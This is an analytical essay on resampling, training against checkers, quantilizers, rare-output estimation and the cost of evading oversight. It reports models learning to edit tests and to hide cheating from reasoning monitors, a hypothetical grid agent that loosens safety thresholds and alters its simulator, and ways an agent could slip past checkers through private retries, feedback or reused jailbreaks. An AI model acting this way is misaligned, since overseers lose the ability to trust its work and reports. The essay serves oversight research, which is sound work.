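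Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that a few word choices account for most of the improvement. They generated text with the original 4-billion-parameter model but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the original's. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain in single-attempt success. Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain alone. With 256 attempts, the original model with substitutions solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. However, each attempt used more compute because both models had to run at every token.

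*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some problems that the original model could not solve in 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number that it could solve became unsolvable. A fall in overall coverage therefore doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new.

*KARL* (2026), which trained agents to do knowledge tasks, reports improvement at every number of attempts it compared. After three rounds of training, one attempt scored as well as the best of eight from the original model, and the best of two beat the original's best of 16. KARL's developers take this as evidence of new ability. The evidence seems weaker than that, because multiplying a low success rate by eight would have the same effect even if the original model could eventually solve every task. Sixteen attempts are too few to distinguish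 new ability from a higher success rate on tasks the original could already solve.

A controlled experiment explains some of the disagreement. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. The initial training covered problems with two to ten operations. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning raised single-attempt success but not coverage with 128 attempts. On longer problems, it raised coverage by as much as 42% when it used problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the model could previously solve only occasionally. An answer counted only if every step was right, so lucky guesses can't explain the gain.

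A model learns almost nothing from problems far beyond its ability. A common setup makes eight attempts at a problem and rewards those that do better than the group's average. If the success rate is 1%, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time, so none beats the average and none is rewarded. If the success rate is one in a million, the first success takes 125,000 groups on average. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues from this that standard training has no effective way to go beyond what a model can already reach, and proposes a graded sequence of problems instead.

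*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models can build new abilities out of smaller tasks they already solve. The arithmetic of multi-step tasks makes this plausible. If each of 20 steps succeeds half the time, the whole task succeeds about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter tasks raises each step's success rate to 90%, the whole task succeeds 12% of the time, even if the model never solved it during training. This would look like a new ability if the original model had been tested with only 1,000 attempts, but 10 million attempts would probably have shown that it could already solve the task on rare occasions.

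That difference in labels matters little for the number of attempts a pass takes, because either way an impractically long search shrinks to about eight attempts. The loss of coverage matters more to users who can make many attempts at each problem, since they may solve more problems with the original model. Most of this evidence comes from small models, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would eventually give a model more coverage than the original.

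### Learning from the checker's mistakes

Training reinforces false accepts as much as good work, because the checker gives both the same reward. In the example with 220 accepted attempts, a model that imitated those attempts perfectly would produce unacceptable work 18% of the time, down from 80% for the original model. But the checker, which rejected 95% of the original model's unacceptable attempts, would reject none of the new model's, because the new model learned only from outputs that pass. The false accept rate f would rise from 5% to 100%, and resampling against the same checker would no longer filter anything out.

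Reinforcement learning can also raise the share of bad work above its level among the accepted samples. Suppose that 1,000 attempts at a coding task include 100 honest solutions, 890 cheats that the model plans openly in its written reasoning, and ten cheats that it never mentions there. A monitor that reads the reasoning rejects the 890 and accepts the other 110. Rejection sampling then returns a silent cheat about 9% of the time (10 of 110), however long it runs. Reinforcement learning rewards the same 110 outputs, but their proportions can change during training, and the model may shift towards silent cheating if that is easier to learn.

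*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports such a shift at OpenAI. It first describes a training run for what was then the company's most advanced model. The model found two ways to pass coding tasks without running all the tests, and both spread to nearly every training environment before the researchers fixed the bugs that allowed them. A monitor based on GPT-4o, whose judgments did not affect the reward, caught 95% of these cases when it could read the model's reasoning, but 60% when it saw only the actions and final outputs.

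A monitor that good seems worth adding to the reward. To test this, the researchers trained a less advanced model on coding tasks where it could edit the tests but was told not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. When the reward depended only on passing the tests, the model soon learned to cheat, and the cheating was so explicit in its reasoning that the monitor caught nearly every case by halfway through training. In a second run, the reward also depended on not triggering the monitor, which read only the model's reasoning.

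The second model wrote more honest solutions and cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. The model's reasoning looked like ordinary work on the problem, but it then changed a test to make it pass. A developer relying only on the monitor would have thought the model had stopped cheating.

Baker and colleagues also used the monitor to filter finished attempts, with up to 32 draws per task. Early in training, the model trained against the monitor was strictly better than the one that wasn't, with more honest solutions and no more cheating among its accepted attempts. About a quarter of the way through, cheating among its accepted attempts began to rise quickly, while the other model's stayed low. Midway through, it could always produce an acceptable attempt, but the filter made almost no difference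 to how often it cheated. The other model often failed to produce an acceptable attempt in 32 draws. The researchers could see the rise in cheating only because they had a separate test for it. The cheats were also simple, and a monitor that saw the model's actions as well would have been harder to get past.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a similar effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. In that run, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. During training, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to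 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, undiscussed shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while discussed ones fell by only about 10%. Counting suspicious words would then greatly exaggerate the improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model less likely to discuss them. This comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, which could have come from the rest of the training.

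## Does limited sampling keep rare bad outputs rare?

Unlike training, resampling only selects from the generator's own attempts, which limits how much more common it can make a rare output. Suppose a single attempt produces some type of bad output with probability q.

In rejection sampling, the returned output is of that type with probability P(bad and accepted)/P(accepted). The numerator can't exceed q and the denominator is the pass rate s, so the probability is at most

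q/s.

In best-of-n, the winner is one of the n attempts, so it can be of the bad type only if at least one attempt is. Adding up the chances for the n attempts gives a limit of

nq.

These limits hold whatever the checker prefers, even if it gives the bad type its highest score.

If q is one in a billion and n = 1,000, on average at most one answer in a million is of the bad type. A million answers take a billion attempts, and the generator produces one such output per billion attempts on average. Selection can't return a bad output that the generator never wrote, so at ten cents an attempt, each bad output returned costs at least $100 million in sampling on average.

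A large service can do that much sampling in normal operation. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. If q is one in a billion, one attempt per message would produce two or three bad outputs a day, while best-of-1,000 could return up to 2,500.

The same limits apply to rare good outputs. If a generator produces a particular proof once in a billion attempts, best-of-1,000 returns it at most once in a million answers, however good the checker is.

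### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned this kind of limit into a decision rule called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the work, which Taylor presented at a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by expected utility and, like the top-fraction rule for answers, picks one at random from the top 1/M.

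A quantilizer that samples from the top 1/M of actions makes any action at most M times as likely as in the base distribution, so its expected harm is at most M times as high. M is 10 for the top 10% of actions and 100 for the top 1%. This bound holds for any kind of harm that can't be negative, including kinds the designer forgot to put in the utility function. MIRI's example is a system built to cure cancer, which could reduce cancer rates by increasing deaths from some other disease. A person would almost never choose that plan, so a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it either, even if it scores very well.

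The forum post *when to use quantilization* explains why no other rule with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility. If a rule made some action more than M times as likely, the guarantee would fail if all the harm came from that action. So a rule can multiply each action's probability by at most M. The best such rule multiplies the probabilities of the highest-utility actions by M until they add up to 1, and never takes the others. This is the same as picking at random from the top 1/M.

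The guarantee costs some performance, because a quantilizer usually passes over the best action it knows of. For illustration, suppose that the utilities of ordinary actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top 1/M then averages 1 − 1/(2M). If ordinary actions also do hidden harm of 0.005 on average, the results are:

| M | Average utility | Largest possible hidden harm | Guaranteed net value |
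|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.495 |

If the base distribution has average hidden harm h, the best choice here is M = 1/√(2h), so reducing h to a hundredth of its value allows ten times as much selection.

This calculation assumes that hidden effects are never good and may be arbitrarily bad. If the harm from any action has a known maximum, *when to use quantilization* points out that taking the best-looking action can give a better guarantee than quantilization. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee, because the average hidden effect of ordinary actions might be small only because a large benefit cancels a large harm. Selection could then keep the harm and lose the benefit.

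### Filtering or training against the same score?

Best-of-n is an approximate quantilizer with the generator as its base distribution. Does that make it safer than training the generator on the same score? Researchers argued about this in the comments on Buck (2022), in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

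A commenter called davidad made the case for filtering. Raters make systematic mistakes, such as preferring a well-argued fabrication to "I don't know". But in ordinary text, the features raters look for tend to correlate with real quality, and a model trained to predict text reproduces that correlation. Filtering selects from the model's own outputs, so the correlation still helps. Reinforcement learning changes the model and can teach it to produce those features without the quality.

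LawrenceC, another commenter, described a case where the difference is extreme. It has a million equally likely ordinary sentences, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence with a score of 100,000. About 10,000 ordinary sentences score above 99, so a filter that accepts only scores above 99 returns the adversarial sentence about once in 10,000 times. The q/s limit gives the same figure, with q at one in a million and s at 1%.

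Suppose a developer trains the model on these scores, with a penalty on KL divergence from the original. Buck pointed out that the ideal result of such training is the original distribution with each output's probability multiplied by e^(score/β) and then rescaled, where β is the strength of the penalty. To keep the adversarial sentence below about half of all outputs, β must be at least about 7,200. With β that high, the best ordinary sentence is only 1.4% more likely than the worst, so the training achieves almost nothing. With a much weaker penalty, the model writes the adversarial sentence nearly every time.

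The problem in this example comes from the enormous score, and capping all scores at 100 would remove it. If scores span at most R points, the ideal trained model makes any output at most e^(R/β) times as likely, so training has a limit too. Buck therefore argued that penalized training isn't necessarily worse than best-of-n. Which method does more damage at a given score depends on how scores relate to true quality.

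A toy model in the thread supports davidad's side. A generator blends three components. The first makes its answers both true and persuasive, the second makes them only true, and the third makes them only persuasive. The checker measures persuasiveness. The components have illustrative average strengths of 1, 1 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. With equal weights, answers average 0.67 for truth and 1 for persuasiveness. About one answer in 60 has a persuasiveness of at least 2, and those answers average more than 1.1 for truth. Training that can change only the weights would put all the weight on the third component, which would raise average persuasiveness to 2 but reduce average truth to zero.

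Filtering can't always match the trained model, though. If the third component had a strength of 5, the trained model would average 5 for persuasiveness, and only about one in 10 billion of the original model's answers would do as well. At ten cents an attempt, finding one would cost about $1 billion.

Paul Christiano objected that the trained model in this example does badly because it can't represent the distribution that filtering produces. With a KL penalty, only such a limitation can cause this mismatch. The commenter who posted the example also doubted that it explains the overoptimization seen in practice, since real reward models can fail under best-of-n too and the one in the example doesn't.

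Others in the thread questioned whether filtering would still look safe if people pushed it as far as training. Erik Jenner suggested that it may seem safer only because filtering until the scores match a trained model's is impractical. Rohin Shah expected filtering to have more trouble with extreme outputs than training, because it can raise the score only by selecting rarer outputs, while training can also change how the model produces its answers. LawrenceC noted that reinforcement learning often finds sentences more than 30 nats from the original distribution. Best-of-n would need about 10 trillion attempts to go that far, and LawrenceC did not think the result would clearly be safe.

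The nq limit supports this last point, because with 10 trillion attempts it gives no protection against anything more common than one in 10 trillion. Filtering therefore seems safer mainly when n is small, and its cost usually keeps n small. The forum post *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* discusses measuring optimization in bits, where k bits means choosing among 2^k random samples. This describes gradient descent poorly, because gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, improves one point step by step instead of choosing among random ones.

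### Measuring a rate too low to sample

To use either limit, a developer needs to know that q is small. Direct sampling takes about 3 billion attempts without a bad output to rule out a rate above one in a billion. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that with far fewer attempts, the result almost always looks the same whether q is 10^−10 or 10^−20.

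One way around this is *importance sampling*, which draws from an altered distribution in which the rare event is common, then gives each hit a smaller weight to correct for the change. Suppose an input that triggers the bad output normally comes up once in a million draws, and the altered distribution produces it half the time. Each hit then counts as 1/500,000, so the average over all draws comes out at the correct rate of one in a million.

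Wu and Hilton estimated how often small language models with one, two and four layers would give a particular token the highest probability on random inputs. The true probabilities, between one in a billion and one in 100,000, came from 4.3 billion runs per model and input distribution. Each estimation method had only 65,536 runs.

They compared importance sampling with *activation extrapolation*, which fits a distribution to the model's internal values and uses it to estimate the probability of events too rare to observe. One version splits the internal state just before the output into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs yield 4.3 billion synthetic states. Both approaches beat direct sampling, and importance sampling was generally the more accurate of the two. But if importance sampling finds no input that triggers the output, its estimate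 is zero.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, try to avoid such zeros by *splitting* the event into stages. If an event requires passing nine thresholds, and one in ten of the cases that reach each threshold passes it, the event's probability is one in a billion, but each stage is common enough to measure. They apply this to the model's internal states instead of its inputs. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the method beat the pairing method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model.

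The pairing method tends to overestimate, because the two parts are uncorrelated but not independent. It could do better when the scoring punished underestimates much more heavily than overestimates. Overestimates are also safer for anyone relying on the nq limit, because nq is still a valid limit if the estimate of q is too high, while an estimate of zero makes any amount of sampling look safe.

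These two studies varied the input and always took the model's top choice. Resampling does the opposite, drawing different outputs for the same prompt, and the method of Liu and colleagues fits that case directly. It works as follows:

1. The model starts N responses, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. At set points, the method pauses the responses and groups them by signs of where they are heading, such as the model's internal state.
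3. It gives each group about the same number of continuations, copying responses in small groups and dropping some from large ones. Each group keeps its total weight.
4. At the end, it adds up the weights of the responses that turned out bad.

For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 responses look as if they might turn bad. Together they have a weight of 0.01. If the method expands them to 500 copies, each copy has a weight of 0.00002. Half the computation then goes to the suspicious group, but the group's total weight is still 0.01.

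Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average no matter how the method groups the responses, and they report better efficiency than direct sampling on safety tasks with both small and modern large models. Being correct on average is only modest reassurance, since direct sampling is also correct on average and still usually returns zero for a very rare event. The method also needs a precise definition of the bad event, usually a cutoff on a learned evaluator's score. The estimate therefore leaves out bad outputs that the evaluator doesn't recognize or that nobody thought to define.

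### When the limits give no protection

Even an accurate estimate of q doesn't help much if q is large. With q = 1%, nq reaches 1 at n = 100. If the checker ranks the bad type first, best-of-100 returns it 63% of the time and best-of-1,000 almost always. If a generator often produces bad outputs, a few samples are enough to get one past a checker that ranks them highly.

q also depends on the generator and the kind of prompt. Wu and Hilton warn that inputs that are very rare in testing can become much more common in use, especially when someone chooses them to cause trouble. An estimate from ordinary prompts may therefore be far too low for an attacker's prompt. Further training can also raise q, so a developer needs an estimate for each new version of the model.

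Feedback between attempts causes a similar problem. The proof of the nq limit doesn't require independent attempts, but it does require each to have a probability of at most q. If the generator learns from each rejection what the checker accepts, later attempts can have a much higher probability, and the limit becomes the sum of the probabilities for all attempts.

The limits can fail completely when selection happens at every step. In the example of a 20-step output with two options per step, any particular sequence has a probability of about one in a million. Sampling with a process check that accepts only the steps of that sequence produces it every time, after drawing 40 steps on average. Two full attempts would also take 40 steps, but the nq limit for them is about one in 500,000. If the process check favoured a bad sequence, guided search would make it common with little sampling, although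 the generator might never have written it unaided.

Quantilizers have the same weakness, and MIRI notes that ordinary ones behave poorly in repeated games. A system that picks from the top 10% of actions ten times in a row can make a particular series of actions up to 10 billion times as likely. So for a coding agent that makes hundreds of decisions in a session, it matters whether the developer selects among finished sessions or single actions. Best-of-10 on finished sessions raises the probability of any type of session at most tenfold.

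### Why a little optimization can be safe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more general argument for limiting optimization. In the paper's model, a designer gives an agent a proxy reward that depends only on outcomes. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

The paper compares a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment with an extremely capable agent pursuing an arbitrary goal. The policy is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies still. The agent does much worse, because it rearranges the world to suit its goal. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two levels.

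Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that did nothing, or acted at random, would leave the grid about as safe as before.

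The first theorem gives a minimum for how much information about the designer's preferences the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. In bits, it is at least

(1/a) · KL(V, v).

Here a is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. V is the safety threshold, and v is slightly above the average result of pursuing an arbitrary goal. KL(V, v) is the divergence between two coin flips that come up heads with probabilities V and v. The factor 1/a appears because most of the good outcomes a designer might describe turn out to be impossible, so the description has to include many alternatives.

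The theorem has strong conditions. Learning that one outcome is good must give no information about any other outcome, and which outcomes are attainable must be unrelated to which are good. Real preferences are more regular, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes with identical rewards, but the groups must still be unrelated to one another. Marklund and colleagues leave fuller forms of generalization to future work.

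The minimum also depends heavily on the values of V, v and a. With V = 0.5, v = 0.01 and a at one in a billion, it is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which a developer could supply. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of such outcomes. The formula would give a total that large only if the chance of an arbitrary goal leading to an acceptable outcome were astronomically small.

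Their third theorem, Goldilocks' Law, concerns a weaker agent. The agent starts by giving equal probability to each of the best policies it could choose without knowledge of the environment. It then multiplies each policy's probability by e^(λ · expected proxy reward) and rescales. This is the same formula as for training with a KL penalty, with λ in place of 1/β. When λ is zero, the proxy has no influence, and as λ grows, the agent approaches the unlimited optimizer.

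The theorem requires finite sets of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the starting policies differ in true value. Under those conditions, however little information the designer can supply, some proxy and positive λ let the agent do better on average than the starting policies. The proof uses a proxy that adds independent noise to a scaled-down version of the true reward. For very small λ, the improvement is proportional to λ times the variance in true value among the starting policies. The noise has no systematic effect when λ is this small because it is unrelated to true value.

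This fits the rise and fall of quality that Gao and colleagues measured with reward models. But the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and λ exist, and the best λ may bring only a tiny improvement.

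## When can oversight rely on evasion being expensive?

Limits on selection help only against outputs that a generator rarely writes. If it writes unacceptable work often, or on purpose, the remaining protection is the checker's false accept rate f and the price of each attempt. Anyone who relies on that price is assuming four things:

1. Unacceptable outputs rarely pass, so f is small.
2. Each attempt has a cost, c.
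3. Attempts are blind, meaning that a rejection doesn't make the next attempt more likely to pass.
4. The total, c/f on average, is more than a pass is worth, or more than anyone could spend unnoticed.

Suppose passing the checker is worth V dollars to someone, and each blind attempt costs c dollars and passes with probability f. An attempt is worth making only if f·V is greater than c. At ten cents an attempt, if a pass is worth $1,000, cost alone deters them when f is below 1 in 10,000. If a pass is worth $1 million, f must be below 1 in 10 million.

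An AI agent doesn't pay for its own computing, so it is limited only by how much it can use without anyone noticing. OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day, and 1% of that would pay for 240 attempts at ten cents each. If 1% of attempts pass (f = 1%), at least one would pass on 91% of days. If one in a million passes, the chance of any passing would be about 6% over a year of 250 working days, but a company with 1,000 such researchers could still expect about 60 passes a year.

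### How the assumptions fail

The false accept rate f depends on the generator as well as the checker. Stronger models' mistakes pass unit tests more often than weaker models' mistakes, and training against a checker can push f towards 100%. A rate measured on ordinary mistakes is therefore a poor guide to deliberate evasion. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) showed that enough attempts can produce training data that passes a safety screen and still makes a model misaligned.

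METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a test in which a researcher from the evaluation group took the place of an AI model inside Anthropic and got past the company's monitors with modest effort. According to METR, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the notes and brainstorming.

The cost of an attempt may be falling 13-fold a year or hardly at all, depending on how one measures it. A bigger problem is that the overseer never sees some attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of passing (f = 1%), a generator that can run its own copy of the checker needs 100 private attempts on average to find one that passes. It then submits only that one, so the overseer sees no rejections. A generator that can predict the verdict in its own reasoning gets some of the same benefit without a copy.

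Attempts also stop being blind once one succeeds, because whoever made it may be able to reuse the same method. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time expert testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, though testers could still bypass every system in some way. If an expert charges $200 an hour and takes five hours, the search costs $1,000, or ten cents per use when spread over 10,000 later uses. Developers can shorten the time that a method stays reusable by finding and closing the gap.

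### Why the argument works in cryptography

Cryptographers routinely rely on evasion taking a lot of computation, and they have worked out how retries affect this protection. In an *interactive proof*, a prover tries to convince a verifier of a claim, such as that the prover knows a secret key. The verifier sends a random challenge, and the prover must answer it. In a typical protocol, a prover who doesn't know the key can prepare for one challenge and hope that the verifier picks it. With C equally likely challenges, this succeeds with probability κ = 1/C, and the verifier sees every failure.

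The *Fiat–Shamir transformation* removes the need for a live verifier. The prover computes the challenge by applying a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, to the prover's own opening message. Anyone can check the result later, which makes the method useful for digital signatures. But a cheating prover can now try one opening message after another in private until the hash gives a challenge that the prover can answer. With Q hashes, plus one last guess submitted without hashing, the chance of success is

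1 − (1 − κ)^(Q+1), or about (Q + 1)κ when this is small.

Attema, Fehr and Klooß (2023), in *Fiat-Shamir Transformation of Multi-Round Interactive Proofs (Extended Version)*, proved that (Q + 1)κ is also an upper limit for a broad class of interactive proofs, whatever strategy the cheating prover uses. Attema, Fehr and colleagues (2026), in *The Fiat–Shamir Transformation of (Γ1, . . . , Γμ)-Special-Sound Interactive Proofs*, extended the result to a wider class that includes many modern protocols. Both results assume that the hash function is perfectly random.

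Designers can then choose κ small enough that even many retries are unlikely to succeed. With κ = 2^−128, a cheating prover who computes 2^80 hashes (about 10^24) succeeds with a probability of about 1 in 280 trillion. Each extra bit in the challenge halves κ. A smaller κ makes the proof somewhat larger or slower, but an honest prover still passes at the first attempt.

The loss can be much worse if a cheating prover can work on one round at a time. Suppose a proof repeats a simple protocol four times in sequence, with 2^32 possible challenges in each round. The chance of guessing all four is again 2^−128. But a prover who computes about a billion hashes for each round has a 22% chance of getting through any one of them, and so about a 1 in 400 chance of getting through all four. The attack uses 4.3 billion hashes in total, which would give a chance of at most 1 in 8 × 10^28 if the (Q + 1)κ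 limit held here. The prover gains this advantage in the same way as a generator in guided search, by getting each step right before starting the next.

In general, a proof with μ challenge rounds can lose a factor of roughly Q^μ. Attema and colleagues showed that this happens in some natural protocols as well as contrived ones. Designers can compensate with a smaller κ, but according to the 2023 paper, they often ignore the loss.

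### The error rate a checker needs

The same reasoning gives a rule for any checker. If each of N unacceptable attempts passes with probability at most f, the chance that at least one passes is at most N·f. To keep the total risk below d, it is enough that

f ≤ d/N.

For a 1% risk over 10,000 attempts, f must be at most one in a million. As with the nq limit for rare outputs, this limit on f has to hold for every attempt, even after feedback. N has to count every attempt by every copy of the generator for as long as the risk limit applies.

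Showing that a checker meets the requirement also takes many attempts. The table gives the number of unacceptable attempts the checker must reject, without a miss, for a tester to be 95% confident that it achieves the required rate.

| Attempts (N) | Largest f for a 1% total risk | Rejections needed to confirm it | Cost at ten cents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | about 300 | $30 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | $3,000 |
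| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | $300,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | about 300 million | $30 million |

Learned checkers usually have error rates measured in percent. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026), single language-model checks approved 18% to 21% of bad outputs on two tasks. At a 20% approval rate, three blind attempts have a 49% chance of getting at least one bad output through. Even at f = 1%, a single attempt uses up a 1% risk allowance.

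Developers can't tighten a learned checker as easily as cryptographers can add a bit to a challenge. Raising the cutoff lowers f, but it also rejects good work, as Bae found when setting strict cutoffs for reward models. The error rate is also estimated from a sample of past outputs, and no theorem guarantees that it holds for a generator searching for outputs the checker wrongly passes.

### Caps and counted rejections

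The simplest way to limit N is to cap the number of attempts. How much a cap hinders honest users depends on how often their work passes. The checker in the opening example accepts 5% of bad attempts and 22% of an honest generator's attempts overall. The table compares that honest generator with one that writes only bad work.

| Attempts allowed | Honest generator gets nothing accepted | Bad work gets through |
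|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 5% |
| 3 | 47% | 14% |
| 10 | 8% | 40% |
| 30 | 0.06% | 79% |

No cap on attempts works well here, because honest attempts pass only about four times as often as bad ones. If f, the chance that a bad attempt passes, were one in a million and everything else stayed the same, a cap of 30 would leave honest users without a passing attempt on 0.3% of tasks and let bad work through on 0.003%. A cap also stops working if an agent can reset the count by reopening the same task under a new name.

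An overseer can also treat each rejection as evidence about the generator. With the checker above, a bad attempt fails 95% of the time and an honest one 78% of the time, so each rejection multiplies the odds that the generator is bad by only 1.2. Ten rejections multiply them by about seven. If one generator in 1,000 is bad, the probability that this one is bad is still below 1% after ten rejections.

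Rejections are much stronger evidence when honest work nearly always passes. Suppose a monitor blocks 95% of harmful actions and 1% of honest ones. Each block then multiplies the odds that the generator is bad by 95, so with the same starting odds, two blocks in a row raise the probability to 90%. A generator that attempts only harmful actions would certainly get one through with unlimited retries, but it has a 10% chance if the overseer stops the session at the second block.

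Long sessions make this rule harder on honest users. An honest session of 100 actions has a 26% chance of at least two blocks, even if the monitor's mistakes are independent. Waiting for a fifth block reduces the chance of wrongly stopping an honest session to about 0.3%, but gives the bad generator a 23% chance of success. A generator can also spread its attempts over many sessions, so the overseer has to combine their counts. Counting blocks can't catch bad work that passes at the first attempt, so the risk can't fall below f.

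Persistent attempts to cheat can be easy to notice when somebody is watching for them. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes an evaluation that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model tried to cheat so persistently that it set off a security alert.

### Feedback and fresh tests

Suppose the checker returns only "accepted" or "rejected", and the search stops at the first acceptance. Every reply before then is "rejected", so the generator could write out all N attempts in advance and do just as well. N·f therefore remains a valid limit.

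That guarantee no longer holds if each rejection comes with even a small comment. With two possible comments, the generator can choose a different next attempt for each. Over 20 attempts, this gives a branching plan with about a million possible attempts instead of a list of 20. With f at one in a million, the limit on the total risk rises from 0.002% to about 100%. The real risk may be far smaller, since most comments don't help that much, but the limit is now too high to rule out evasion.

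Honest users need far more attempts when the checker hides the position of the first wrong step. In the earlier 20-step example, hiding it raised the average from 11 attempts to about 524,000. A developer can avoid much of this increase by using an open set of tests, which gives the agent detailed results while it works, and a hidden set, which gives a single verdict at the end. This works only while the hidden tests stay hidden, and an honest user whose work fails them doesn't find out why.

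Changing the tests between attempts prevents an evader from relying on an output that has already passed. Suppose each bad output fails at least 10% of a large pool of tests, and the checker draws 50 tests from the pool at random. A bad output then passes with a probability of at most 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If it passes once and the tests never change, it will pass every time, but if the checker draws new tests for each attempt, its chance of passing again is still at most about 0.5%.

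But new draws also give failed work another chance. A fixed set of tests rejects the same bad output every time, while a checker that draws new ones may accept it by luck. At 0.5% per submission, about 134 resubmissions give it a 50% chance. The checker can avoid this by keeping the old tests and adding 50 new ones for each attempt. If the generator learns only the verdicts, the chance that a bad attempt ever passes is at most

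0.9^50 + 0.9^100 + 0.9^150 + …,

which is still only about 0.5%, even with unlimited attempts.

An honest user who needs ten attempts now runs 2,750 tests instead of 500. If each test wrongly fails good work once in 1,000 times, good work passes 95% of the time on the first attempt but only 61% of the time on the tenth. The calculation also assumes that the pool can catch every kind of bad output. More tests don't help against work that exploits a fault that no test in the pool checks for.

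### Statistics for unlimited looks

A developer who keeps testing a model until it passes is also resampling. Suppose a statistical test wrongly clears an unsafe model 5% of the time. If the developer repeats the test 20 times with fresh data, the unsafe model has a 64% chance of passing at least once. Some statistical methods stay valid however often the tester looks at the results.

One such method works like a series of bets. Suppose an unacceptable model fails at least 10% of audits, while a good one fails 1%. The tester starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.1 after each pass and by 0.1 after each failure, and approves the model if the score ever reaches 100. For a model that fails a share v of its audits, the average multiplier is

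1.1(1 − v) + 0.1v = 1.1 − v.

For an unacceptable model, v is at least 0.1, so the average multiplier is at most 1 and the score doesn't grow on average. If the tester stops when the score reaches 100, the average final score across all runs is still at most 1. The chance that the score ever reaches 100 is therefore at most 1%, even if the audits continue forever.

Good models have to wait longer for approval. Approval takes at least 49 clean audits, and each failure sets the score back by about 24 passes. A good model needs about 65 audits on average. Every audit also has to count towards the same running score, because each restart from 1 gives an unacceptable model another 1% chance of approval.

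For single outputs, an overseer can spread a total risk d over unlimited attempts by keeping the false accept rate f on attempt j to at most d/(j(j + 1)), because these limits add up to d. With d = 1%, f can be at most 0.5% on the first attempt and about one in a million on the 100th. The checker must therefore get stricter with each attempt, so honest users who need many attempts face the strictest checks.

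### Adding checks

Adding independent checks is an efficient way to make a checker stricter. Suppose each check accepts 1% of bad outputs. At ten cents an attempt, evading one check costs $10 on average. If an output has to pass two checks whose mistakes are independent, only one bad output in 10,000 gets through, and the average cost rises to $1,000. A third such check raises it to $100,000. If each check accepts 95% of good work, all three together accept 86% of it, so honest users lose little.

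The costs of evading two checks multiply only if the checks fail independently. If half of the bad outputs that pass the first check also pass the second, one in 200 bad outputs passes both, and evasion costs only $20. Language-model judges often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies, so adding judges may raise the honest user's costs faster than the evader's.

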